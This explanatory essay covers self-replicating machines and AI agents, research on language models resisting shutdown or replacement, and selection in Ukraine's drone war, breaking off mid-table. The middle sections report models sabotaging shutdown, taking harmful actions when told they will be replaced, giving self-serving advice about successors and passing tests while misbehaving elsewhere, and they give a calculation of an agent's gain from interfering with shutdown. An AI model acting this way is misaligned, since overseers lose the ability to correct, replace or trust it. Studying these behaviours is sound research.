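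Copying an agent takes far fewer resources if all the copies use the same model on somebody else's server, because only the agent's program, instructions and stored notes need to be copied. These can take up less storage than a photograph. But all the copies then depend on that server. Its operator can cut them off, and in a war the enemy can bomb it.

### Von Neumann's machine and the lunar factory

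Software can reproduce without making any hardware. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* states that AI devices can reproduce just by transferring algorithms from one device to another. A program could spread through an army's drones this way without increasing the number of drones. For the drones themselves to multiply with nobody in charge, machines must also make machines.

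In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what this requires in principle. His self-reproducing automaton has four parts:

1. a constructor, which can build any machine from a description if it has the materials;
2. a copier, which duplicates descriptions;
3. a controller, which tells the constructor and the copier when to act;
4. a description of the other three parts.

The constructor reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on. The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy without reading. This avoids an old problem, in which the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Biologists later discovered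 that living cells use DNA in the same two ways. The scheme also allows evolution, because a change in the description passes to all later generations as long as the machine still works.

Von Neumann imagined his machine surrounded by ready-made parts. A real machine would have to make its parts or get them from outside. Engineers call the share of its own parts that a system can make its "closure". Closure was central to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a NASA study carried out in 1980 and published in 1982, which outlined a self-replicating factory on the Moon. Rockets would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes of machinery, which would mine lunar soil, run on solar power, and make the parts to expand itself and build further factories. Complete closure was a distant goal, and Earth would keep supplying components that were too hard to make on the Moon, particularly electronics.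 Engineers call such imports "vitamins", because animals also need small amounts of substances their bodies can't make.

High closure can greatly reduce imports without ending dependence on them. If a factory of mass *M* can make a share *c* of its own mass, then

$$\text{imports for each new factory} = (1-c)\,M$$

NASA never built its 100-tonne factory. With 90 per cent closure, the factory would need 10 tonnes of imports for each copy, and with 99 per cent closure it would need one tonne. In either case, it would stop reproducing if the imports stopped.

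### What a drone factory would have to import

A fully automated factory might make two-kilogram drones and produce everything in them except 20 grams of chips, giving it a closure of 99 per cent by weight. If it built 10,000 drones a month, it would use 200 kilograms of chips a month, so a stockpile of 2.4 tonnes would last a year. With power and raw materials, the factory could keep making weapons long after its owners had gone, but it would stop when the chips ran out.

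To reproduce, the factory would have to build not only drones but another factory, including robot arms, machine tools and control computers, which all contain chips too. As the number of factories grew, they would use up the stockpile of chips faster. If the number doubled every year, enough chips for a thousand factories would last about ten years, and half of them would be used in the final year.

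Chips are the hardest part to make. A modern chip plant costs billions of dollars and needs extremely pure silicon and chemicals, as well as machines that print patterns far too small to see. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the printing machines for the most advanced chips, and it buys their parts from suppliers in many countries. A cheap drone can use simpler chips, but these also come from specialised plants. The factory in the example would in reality also need to import other things, such as battery cells, magnets for the motors, camera sensors and explosives. To do without all these imports, the machines would have to run mines, refineries and a large part of the world's electronics industry. No war in the near future is likely to produce a self-reproducing drone in this full sense.

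An army has little reason to build machines that can fully reproduce themselves, because it can buy chips. It wants automation to produce more drones per worker, which is possible even if the machines make very few of their own parts.

### Evolving robots under one roof

A few research groups have built robots that can produce offspring with outside help. When *Robot Evolution* appeared in 2021, no 3D printer could produce a whole robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors, so the paper describes a process that combines printing with assembly. A computer creates a new design by mixing the digital descriptions of two parent robots or randomly altering one of them. A printer then makes the body parts, robot arms fetch the remaining components from a store and assemble everything, and the new robot receives its software. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project demonstrated this kind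 of hands-free construction in 2019, but the process depends on somebody refilling the store with ready-made components.

The same paper proposes making the dependence permanent. Robots would be able to reproduce only in a central facility, where people could limit the number built each day, test each new robot before releasing it, and halt the process with a "kill switch". In case robots found another way to reproduce, people could also control the supply of an ingredient that robots need to function. Chips would be the obvious choice. According to HUN-REN, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems in general under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

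One missile could end production that is concentrated in a single facility, so an army under attack has good reason to spread its factories out, stockpile components near the front and let each site work without contact with headquarters. These measures also make it harder for people to stop production that has gone wrong. Central control of software is harder still, because nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. People can still control access to the data-centre hardware that runs the models, at least for large ones.

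### From copies to variants

An AI agent whose copies are all identical can't evolve, just as a computer worm can't, because the copies that defenders miss are no better at hiding than the ones they find.

Early self-replicating robots had the same limitation. In 2005 researchers demonstrated robots, made of modules called Molecubes, that could assemble replicas of themselves. *Robot Evolution* notes that these robots couldn't evolve, because they had no genetic description that could change, and each replica was identical to the original. They also didn't meet the condition in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* that machines keep getting better at replicating.

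Copying errors won't supply much variation. If a transfer leaves one undetected error in every 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about one copy in 125 of a one-terabyte model will contain a wrong bit, and most of these errors would make no noticeable difference. A simple checksum, which compares the copy with the original, catches nearly all of them. Shvartzman and Ram point out that in most experiments with evolving neural networks, an outside algorithm copies the genotype and adds the mutations. An agent without such an algorithm would need another source of variation.

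Rana and Singh list places where an AI system could carry inherited changes. Some are in or close to the model: adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust its behaviour), fine-tunes (versions with further training) and merges (combinations of several models' weights, much as sexual reproduction combines genes). Others are in the agent's instructions, memories, tools and code. They cite Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a single continuous run, and which can also update the model during that run.

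An agent passes on what it learns only if the copy includes it. The Fudan agents kept their recent conversation in a list and dropped the oldest parts when it grew too long. Copying the project's files transferred the program that maintained the list, but probably not the list itself, so each new agent would have started without its parent's experience. If the agent saved notes to a file and copied that too, its offspring would start with whatever it had learned about finding computers. Animals can't pass on acquired knowledge through their genes, and HUN-REN's account of the work by Müller and colleagues lists the inheritance of acquired traits as one reason AI could evolve faster than living things.

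If the only available computer is too small for the full model, an agent may have to compress its weights to copy itself there. All the descendants of that copy would inherit the compression, making them slightly less capable but able to run on more machines. Short programs had a similar advantage in Tierra when every program got an equal slice of time.

Changes made on purpose can also go wrong. If an agent edits each copy it makes, and half of the edits destroy the copy's ability to reproduce, the agent must make two copies on average to leave one working successor, even before defenders delete any. Retraining a whole model takes several times as much memory as running it, so an agent on borrowed hardware could more easily rewrite its instructions and notes than change its weights. Most of the early variation among self-copying agents would therefore probably be in small text files, which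 can change how an agent uses its model's abilities but can't make the model itself much more capable.

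## Whether AI agents act to persist, and whether that needs feelings

A single instruction, such as to keep a service running whatever happens, can be enough to make an AI agent act to persist. Some AI models also do so without such an instruction. Natural selection works the same way whatever makes a copy resist deletion, as long as its successors inherit the resistance. But no one can tell whether selection has already shaped AI systems without finding out where the behaviour came from.

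### Persistence without a wish to persist

Flu viruses have no nerves, yet they keep changing in ways that get past people's immunity, as if they were trying to stay in circulation. This happens because strains that immune systems fail to recognise leave more descendants. Rainey (2023) compares viruses with digital organisms, which are self-copying programs like those in Tierra. Cases like these are why Hendrycks can call behaviour selfish without assuming selfish intent.

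Boudry gives the example of a moth with deceptive wing markings. The moth doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but its genes have an "interest" in the deception because their future numbers depend on it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of speaking about such cases, which he called the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. People do this when they say that a chess program wants to win.

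Saying that an AI agent "wants to survive" makes a prediction about its behaviour without implying that it feels anything. The description is useful only if it predicts that behaviour better than "it wants to finish its task" or "it is playing an AI that wants to survive", and researchers can test with experiments which description predicts best.

### Three sources of the same behaviour

Selection over generations is one way AI agents might come to act to persist. Boudry regards it as a proven way of producing selfish creatures that works in software as well as in living things.

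A system may also protect itself for the sake of some other goal, which is known as instrumental convergence. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off and try to copy itself onto other machines, because it can't win games while it is off. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

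A simple calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose an overseer will shut an agent down with probability *g* if the agent does nothing, and with a lower probability *f* if it interferes. Let *U* be how well the agent expects to achieve its goal if it keeps running, and *P* how well if it is shut down. Then its expected gain from interfering is

$$\big[fP + (1-f)U\big] - \big[gP + (1-g)U\big] = (g-f)(U-P)$$

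This is positive whenever *U* is greater than *P*, whatever the goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. The theorem also covers the reverse case, in which an agent seeks shutdown because it does better that way by its own standards. The guidance program of a one-way munition would be an example, because it completes its task by being destroyed.

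Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the shutdown, not about the interference itself. If interference itself counts against the agent's goals by more than (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*), the agent doesn't interfere with the button. Thorstad makes a related objection to Omohundro's argument. An agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and staying switched on can serve one of them while harming its goals overall. Boudry goes further and calls the argument "weak and speculative".

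The remaining source is imitation of human writing, which describes many people who fear death and many fictional computers that refuse to be turned off. A language model that learns to predict such text may behave the same way when it controls real tools. Natural selection contributes indirectly, because it gave human writers their fear of death, but it did not act on the AI systems themselves.

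Each source predicts a different result when an experimenter changes the conditions.

| Source | What the experimenter changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Survival as a means to a goal | Lets the agent finish its task before the shutdown | Resistance disappears |
| Imitation | Alters the story, the agent's role or the texts it learned from | Resistance rises or falls with the change |
| Selection | Follows many generations, with tasks and training texts held constant | Resistance spreads because resistant variants leave more successors |

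The sources of this behavior can also combine. An agent might copy itself because it is imitating a character in a novel, and selection could then favor the copies that most persistently copy themselves.

### Agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents based on eight language models in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used one unit of energy per step if it stayed in place and two if it moved, and it gained 50 when it found a food source. It could share energy with nearby agents, kill them and take their energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. It died when its energy ran out. The agents received these rules but no instruction to survive or reproduce.

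With plenty of food, agents based on GPT-4o-mini reproduced so readily that their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers didn't repeat this with other models because running so many agents cost too much. In a longer test of several models, with the population capped at 60, only agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked others.

In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

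These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

The last test examined whether agents would follow an instruction that put their survival at risk. The researchers told each agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models set off in every trial. When it led through poison that the instructions described as deadly, compliance fell from 100 per cent to 33 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time, though on average they got only about half as far as on the safe route.

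Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models survival-oriented habits, which would make the behavior imitation. The effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o fits that explanation. But the poison test fits Omohundro's argument equally well, because an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure. The rules also mentioned dying and killing, and each agent saw a running count of the steps it had survived and a list of its descendants. A person given the same information would probably assume that the goal was to survive and have offspring. Masumori and Ikegami also write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked anyone in the starvation test.

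The agents reproduced, but the experiment doesn't show selection. Masumori and Ikegami report no inherited differences between one parent's offspring and another's, and every agent in the reproduction test ran on the same model.

### Shutdown before and after the task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the most widely discussed shutdown test. By Thorstad's account, they gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2 per cent.

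In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test at Google DeepMind, with 1,000 trials of Gemini 2.5 Pro for each condition. They counted only immediate compliance as a success, so their failures include trials in which the model merely hesitated or looked around first.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
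| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three conditions. The bottom row matches the prediction in the table of sources for survival as a means to an end. The row above it counts against a general drive to survive, because a model with such a drive should resist most when it faces being wiped. Complying in all 1,000 trials doesn't prove that the model would never resist. If it resisted in three of every 1,000 trials on average, it would still comply throughout a run of 1,000 about 5 per cent of the time.

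Gemini's written reasoning suggests that imitation, or at least a sense of taking part in a puzzle, also contributed. In trials without advance instructions, a third of its failures to comply immediately included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after an advance instruction, but 89 per cent of them included such reasoning.

The results of another experiment are harder to explain as models trying to finish a task. Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put models in fictional companies that planned to replace them. Most of the models still took a harmful action even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would pursue the same aims. Lynch and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what the company needed, or suspicion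 of the setup, but they suspected a mixture.

### Models that judge their own replacements

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead of resistance. They showed a model the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether the newer one, which scored slightly better on average, should replace the older. The model answered once in the role of the older system and once in the role of the newer. If it recommended keeping the older system when answering as that system, but replacing it when answering as the newer one, it must have based its advice on its role, since the scores were the same.

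Across 1,000 such scenarios, 13 of 23 models gave this self-serving pair of answers more than 40 per cent of the time. Rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. Random answers would produce this pair 25 per cent of the time and its self-defeating opposite equally often, but Migliarini and colleagues found the opposite extremely rare. The bias was strongest when the newer system was less than two percentage points better. When the older system was a known security risk, most of the six models retested still showed the bias in more than 40 per cent of scenarios.

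The bias fell from 86 to 42 per cent in one small model when it could reason before answering. This is some evidence against Omohundro's explanation, because a bias that came from planning ahead should have increased with more time to reason. But reasoning may also help a model notice that it is taking a test, and adding the words "This is an evaluation" lowered a larger reasoning model's rate from 33 to 20 per cent.

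Role-playing could explain much of the effect. A model playing the newer system is supposed to argue for its own installation, and it could do so without fear, as a salesman argues for whatever product he is selling. In the experiment, models' answers differed from a neutral judge's mostly when they spoke as the system facing replacement. This shows which role produces the bias, but not whether the cause is self-preservation or advocacy. A better control would have the model argue for something other than itself, such as a brand of printer that the office may replace.

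Models were also less resistant to successors that resembled them. Describing the newer system as a fine-tuned version of the older one lowered the rate of resistance by 9 points in one model and 17 in another. In a test with real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials, but replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Selection between lineages could in principle produce this pattern, but so could company tuning or ordinary knowledge of which products belong together. Migliarini and colleagues say they can't distinguish the last two explanations with their data.

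### Changing what models read

The best evidence for imitation comes from experiments that change only a model's training texts. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a small language model from scratch. They then gave each version thousands of imagined situations and asked whether an AI assistant would take an acceptable action or a harmful one that would help an AI keep running, gain resources or protect its goals.

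| Training texts | Harmful choices | Harmful choices on topics the added texts didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and articles about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and articles about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random choice between the two options would have produced the harmful one half the time, so the first version showed no strong preference for it. In the last row, texts about well-behaved AI made up only about 1 per cent of the training material, yet they cut the rate of harmful choices by four-fifths. All four versions then went through the same further training in being a helpful assistant. Afterwards, the one trained on ordinary text still made harmful choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one with good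 examples.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a much larger model. They think Claude treated the fictional company scenarios as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. When they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs, its rate of harmful action in a shutdown scenario fell from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories involved the kind of situation in the test.

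Training seems to change a model's behaviour more when the examples include reasons. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which an AI avoided the harmful action reduced the average rate of such actions over three scenarios from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the conversations also explained its values, the rate dropped to about 3 per cent. Reasons can also strengthen self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on short answers about why their continued operation matters, such as the loss of unfinished work. In 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, the version trained on answers with fuller reasons argued most strongly for its own preservation.

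Training on a few pages of text can therefore quickly make software act to persist, which selection would need many generations to do. An army that wanted its software to keep running under attack could train it on reasons to do so, and the software would then act to persist without having been selected for that in battle.

### Playing a part with real tools

Boudry takes such results to mean that models have no goals of their own. He thinks people use the word "goal" both for the drives of evolved creatures, which stay the same in every context and belong to a lasting self, and for the narrow targets of AI systems, which depend on their instructions. He adds that an AI system may be a loose collection of models that start up for one job and then stop. A reply to a reader in the newsletter Human Progress similarly describes shutdown resistance as sophisticated role-play, because models that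 resist under one wording comply perfectly under another.

The test results mostly support this view. Changing the instructions raised Gemini's compliance from 7 to 100 per cent, whereas no instruction would stop a drowning animal from struggling. But evolved drives also depend on context. Well-fed animals avoid risks that starving ones take, and a honeybee will die to defend its hive. Sensitivity to wording is therefore good evidence against a fixed drive to survive in every situation, but weaker evidence against one that depends on context.

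A reader commenting on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article argued that an agent can be dangerous without a lasting drive to survive. If staying switched on helps with most tasks, the agent can work this out for each new task and behave much like a system that has such a drive. One of the researchers replied that a goal that comes from the instructions is far less dangerous, because the same instructions can say that shutdown takes priority. The reader doubted that anyone could list every harmful shortcut in advance.

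War strengthens the reader's side of this argument. An army can tell its agents to obey every shutdown order, but then an enemy can switch them off by forging one. If it tells them to ignore doubtful orders, they have to judge which orders are genuine, and an agent that mistakenly ignored a genuine order would look exactly like one resisting its own side. The clear instruction that produced perfect compliance in the laboratory is hard to give when an enemy is trying to impersonate the person giving it.

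An AI agent that is only playing a role can also have real effects if it has tools. Readers of Boudry's essay pointed to the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out on real computers. If an agent copies itself because that seems to fit the story, the copy is still real. If it also copies its instructions and notes, the new agent starts partway through the same story, so a role can pass from one generation to the next as a gene does. The most serious weakness in Boudry's objection is that selection could then act on a role just as it acts on a drive, even though he is probably right about what present models are doing.

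### Would competition remove feelings or produce them?

Nothing described so far requires an AI system to feel anything. Two well-known arguments reach different conclusions about how competition would affect feelings in the long run.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored futures in which competition gradually eliminates the kinds of being that people care about. In one, minds exist as software and hand over more of their mental work to specialised modules because this is efficient. If modules without consciousness do the work more efficiently, conscious minds are outcompeted. The result could be a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In another, constant work crowds out play, art and friendship. These spread among humans because they once helped people survive and reproduce, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that they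 would continue to do so. As a remedy, he considered a "singleton", a single top-level authority that could restrain the competition. By his argument, a long war between great powers is close to the worst case, because competitive pressure is intense and no such authority exists.

In "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that the machine's condition would affect what it did. They suggested that something like feelings might result. Their proposal draws on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, energy and other conditions within the range it needs to live. In their account, an animal senses how well this is going through feelings such as hunger and pain, which move it to act. They also asked whether an agent that "myopically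 follows orders" until it endangers itself deserves to be called intelligent (quoted in Sims 2022, *Self-Concern Across Scales*). If they are right, selection for machines that look after themselves might produce machines that feel.

Sims uses "self-concern" for a system's tendency to return to conditions in which it can keep maintaining itself, and says that this requires no beliefs, desires or self-awareness. He thinks that in living things it depends on three features: the system controls its own intake and use of energy, its sensors carry information about its body as well as its surroundings, and its parts share a common fate.

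Language-model agents have little of this. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, an agent's energy was a number in the text it received. When the number fell from 300 to 3, nothing in the model grew weaker, and the computer running it drew as much power as before. A battlefield robot that monitors its battery and damage and goes back for repairs comes closer. But an engineer can produce that behaviour with a few rules, and no one thinks a robot vacuum cleaner suffers when it returns to its charger.

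Bostrom's argument works only if unconscious systems can do everything that conscious ones can without using more resources. Man and Damasio show that feelings are useful to animals, but not that machines need them for the same purpose. Evolution can't settle the disagreement by itself, because selection depends on what a system does and the resources it uses. If two drones fly equally well and use the same resources, but only one feels pain, they will leave the same number of successors.

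Asking the systems about their feelings or motives doesn't help, because their answers depend on their instructions and training. Masumori and Ikegami told every agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", so the answers show only that the agents followed instructions. Migliarini and colleagues point out that safety training teaches models to deny that they are motivated to preserve themselves, and the experiments with training texts show that other training can make models argue for self-preservation.

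### Has any of this been selected for?

No published study has shown both that AI systems in use inherit persistence from their predecessors and that the more persistent ones leave more successors. Within one family of products, the rates that Migliarini and colleagues measured fell from 31.8 per cent for GPT-5-Chat to 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.1-Chat, then rose to 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2-Chat. Three versions are too few to measure inheritance, and nothing suggests that OpenAI built GPT-5.2-Chat on GPT-5.1-Chat because of how the earlier model answered questions about its replacement.

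Developers who select on this behavior mostly select against it. Kutasov and colleagues changed Claude's training to remove harmful resistance. That pressure could still favor models that behave well only in tests. The researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios much like the test, hardly ever failed it but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did.

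Researchers could look for selection directly. Thousands of people make modified versions of open-weight models, and many of these versions have a recorded parent. A study could score parents and descendants for persistence, then check whether high-scoring parents tend to have high-scoring descendants and whether they have more descendants. If the scores carried over but made no difference to the number of descendants, persistence would be heritable but not selected for.

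Acting to persist might be favoured if institutions let AI systems advise on their own replacement. Suppose a ministry reviews its planning software every three months and follows the software's advice on whether to replace it. A version that recommends its replacement at 90 per cent of reviews lasts 1.1 reviews on average, and one that does so at 40 per cent lasts 2.5. If engineers usually build new versions from the one in service, the second version has more than twice as long to serve as the basis for new ones. This does not require a war, though a war would give officials less time to question the advice.

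Unfinished tasks, role-play and training texts account for most of the persistence researchers have measured so far, and experimenters have increased or decreased it by changing each of them. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence that selection has shaped these systems. They do show that AI agents already vary in how strongly they resist being replaced, and selection would need such variation to begin.

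## What the drone war in Ukraine has selected for

Nobody has yet seen which AI agents get copied under selection, but selection is easier to observe in weapons, and the war in Ukraine has given a better view of it happening fast than any other war. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have lost enormous numbers of drones and ordered more, and Ukraine now ties many of its orders to confirmed hits.

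Most of the figures come from the Ukrainian government, soldiers and manufacturers, and few outsiders can check them. The fullest account is Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, many with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers.

### Jamming and the answers to it

The most common weapon is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, usually a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. The pilot watches the camera's view through goggles and flies the drone into the target. Molloy puts Ukraine's output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPVs in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, puts 2025 output closer to three million for Ukraine and at about two million for Russia. Even by the lower estimate, Ukrainian production grew 600-fold in three years. *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over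 Russia* (2026), from the Ukrainian army's news outlet ArmyInform, gives a figure of seven million for 2026, but it was published in June, so the figure must be a projection. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes 75 to 85 per cent of front-line casualties to drones.

An ordinary FPV needs one radio signal for commands and another for video, and a jammer blocks both by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. In 2023 most FPVs used frequencies around 868 and 915 megahertz, so jammers had two narrow bands to cover. By 2025 they used frequencies from 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy reports that neither army had enough jammers at the front to cover them all. Many makers also replaced analogue video with digital links that hop between frequencies.

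Jamming still stopped most drones. In EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, a Russian anti-drone commander claims that only ten in 100 Ukrainian drones got through. He had an obvious interest in a low number, but the Ukrainian side gives a similar one. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises interviews with dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. CSIS found that first-person-view (FPV) drones hit their targets 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and 70 to 80 per cent with terminal guidance.

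Terminal guidance software steers the drone for the last stretch of its flight, so the drone can still hit its target if jamming cuts the radio link. The module costs $50 to $100. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. At that price and a 15 per cent hit rate, each hit costs about $2,300. With a $100 module and a 75 per cent hit rate, each hit costs $600.

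The CSIS hit rates are estimates, partly from drone makers, and not results from controlled trials. But the module is cheap enough to pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only from 15 to 20 per cent. Even so, Ukraine bought just 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it produced about two million drones of all kinds. A design that does much better in combat doesn't spread until factories can make it and units know about it.

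Optical fibre protects a drone from jamming without any AI. The drone unreels a hair-thin glass cable that carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on radio warfare, documented Russian drones of this kind on 7 March 2024. Molloy writes that Ukrainians had reproduced them a week later.

One manufacturer told Molloy that their company had already built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Later a 50-kilometre spool cost about $300, so the design became affordable at the same time as jamming made it valuable.

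Fibre-optic drones had their first big success in spring 2025, when a Russian unit called Rubicon used them against Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. Within weeks, the unit damaged or destroyed hundreds of trucks and other vehicles. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* describes the campaign and cites the Ukrainian analyst Tatarigami, who estimates that Russia launches 10,000 FPV drones a day and that, in certain key sectors, 60 per cent of them use fibre.

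The share across the whole front is probably much lower. The Washington Post reported that China shipped 328,000 miles of optical fibre to Russia in August 2025. At 20 kilometres per drone, that would supply about 26,000 drones, or less than three days of launches at Tatarigami's rate. Russia may have other supplies, and shipments may have grown since. It isn't clear which army uses more fibre. StrategyPage's *Winning* gives unsourced fibre shares of 24 per cent for Russia and 32 per cent for Ukraine, while the Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia.

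Cable has its own weaknesses. The spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive. The fibre catches on trees, so pilots have to fly slowly, and soldiers shoot the drones down with shotguns. By May 2026 the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen to about $2,500, several times the price of a basic drone.

Larger attack drones fly hundreds of kilometres, too far for a cable. Russian forces controlled some of theirs through smuggled terminals for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, until Starlink disabled the terminals in February 2026. Russian developers then sped up their move to mesh radio, in which each drone relays signals for the others, so an enemy has to jam nearly all of them to break the network. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Russian guided bombs had become much more accurate despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers credited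 improved satellite navigation.

| Change | Response | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming of two narrow bands, 2023 | Drones spread over 300 to 1,200 megahertz | One to two years | Molloy, from interviews |
| First documented Russian fibre-optic drone, March 2024 | Ukrainian version | One week | Molloy, citing Beskrestnov |
| Jamming of Russian FPVs, 2022–23 | Fibre-optic drones with a large effect in battle, spring 2025 | About two years | Euromaidan Press, from a Ukrainian analyst |
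| Changes in Russian air defence | Major changes to Ukrainian long-range drones | Four to six weeks | Molloy, from interviews |

The intervals in the table differ so much because they measure different things. A workshop can copy an idea in a week, but an army may need a year or more to find suppliers, build production lines and train pilots. Software settings and tactics do change every week, but the drones most units fly change much less often.

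### A price list for hits

Ukraine has put in writing much of how it selects among weapons, which armies usually do in private meetings. Its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, which began in late 2024, gives units points for hits they can prove, and they spend the points on equipment. The rewards have changed since then. Kabachynskyi lists the original ones, Cleave (2026) gives later values, and *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* adds the reward for a capture.

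| Confirmed result | Points at launch | Points after later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 6 | 12 |
| Soldier wounded | not listed | 8 |
| Drone operator killed | not listed | 25 |
| Soldier captured with a drone | not listed | 120 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | 50 |

A design gains or loses orders in several steps:

1. A unit films its strike and submits the video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one submission in which a second drone filmed the body to confirm the death.
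2. Officials check the video and credit the points.
3. The unit orders whatever it wants from an online catalogue called Brave1 Market.
4. Each manufacturer sees its confirmed hits, its share of orders and its rank against similar products on a live dashboard, as ArmyInform's *Real-Time feedback* (2026) explains.
5. The defence ministry combines these results with other combat data in a rating, which determines what it buys from its own budget.

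The last step was an order in March 2026, described in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence changes approach to drone procurement*. Under it, the General Staff lists the technical specifications it needs without naming any brand, and the rating determines which products are bought. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, said that if a drone doesn't fly or doesn't strike targets, "the system simply will not generate demand for it". The ministry spends 80 per cent of the money on proven designs and reserves 20 per cent for new ones, which maintains variation.

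The prices make it possible to estimate how strongly the points favour one design over another. In November 2026 Ukrinform (2026), the state news agency, reported that the National Guard's 1.7 million points were equivalent to $195 million, or about $115 a point. If a drone costs *c* dollars and hits on a fraction *p* of its flights, and each hit earns *v* points, then the number of replacements that an average flight pays for is

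$$R = \frac{115\,p\,v}{c}$$

A design with *R* above 1 earns more than its own replacement. The table counts every hit as killing or destroying the target. It uses the midpoints of the CSIS ranges for the first three rows and a perfect success rate for the fibre-optic drone, which no real drone has.

| Drone and target | Cost | Hit rate | *R* |
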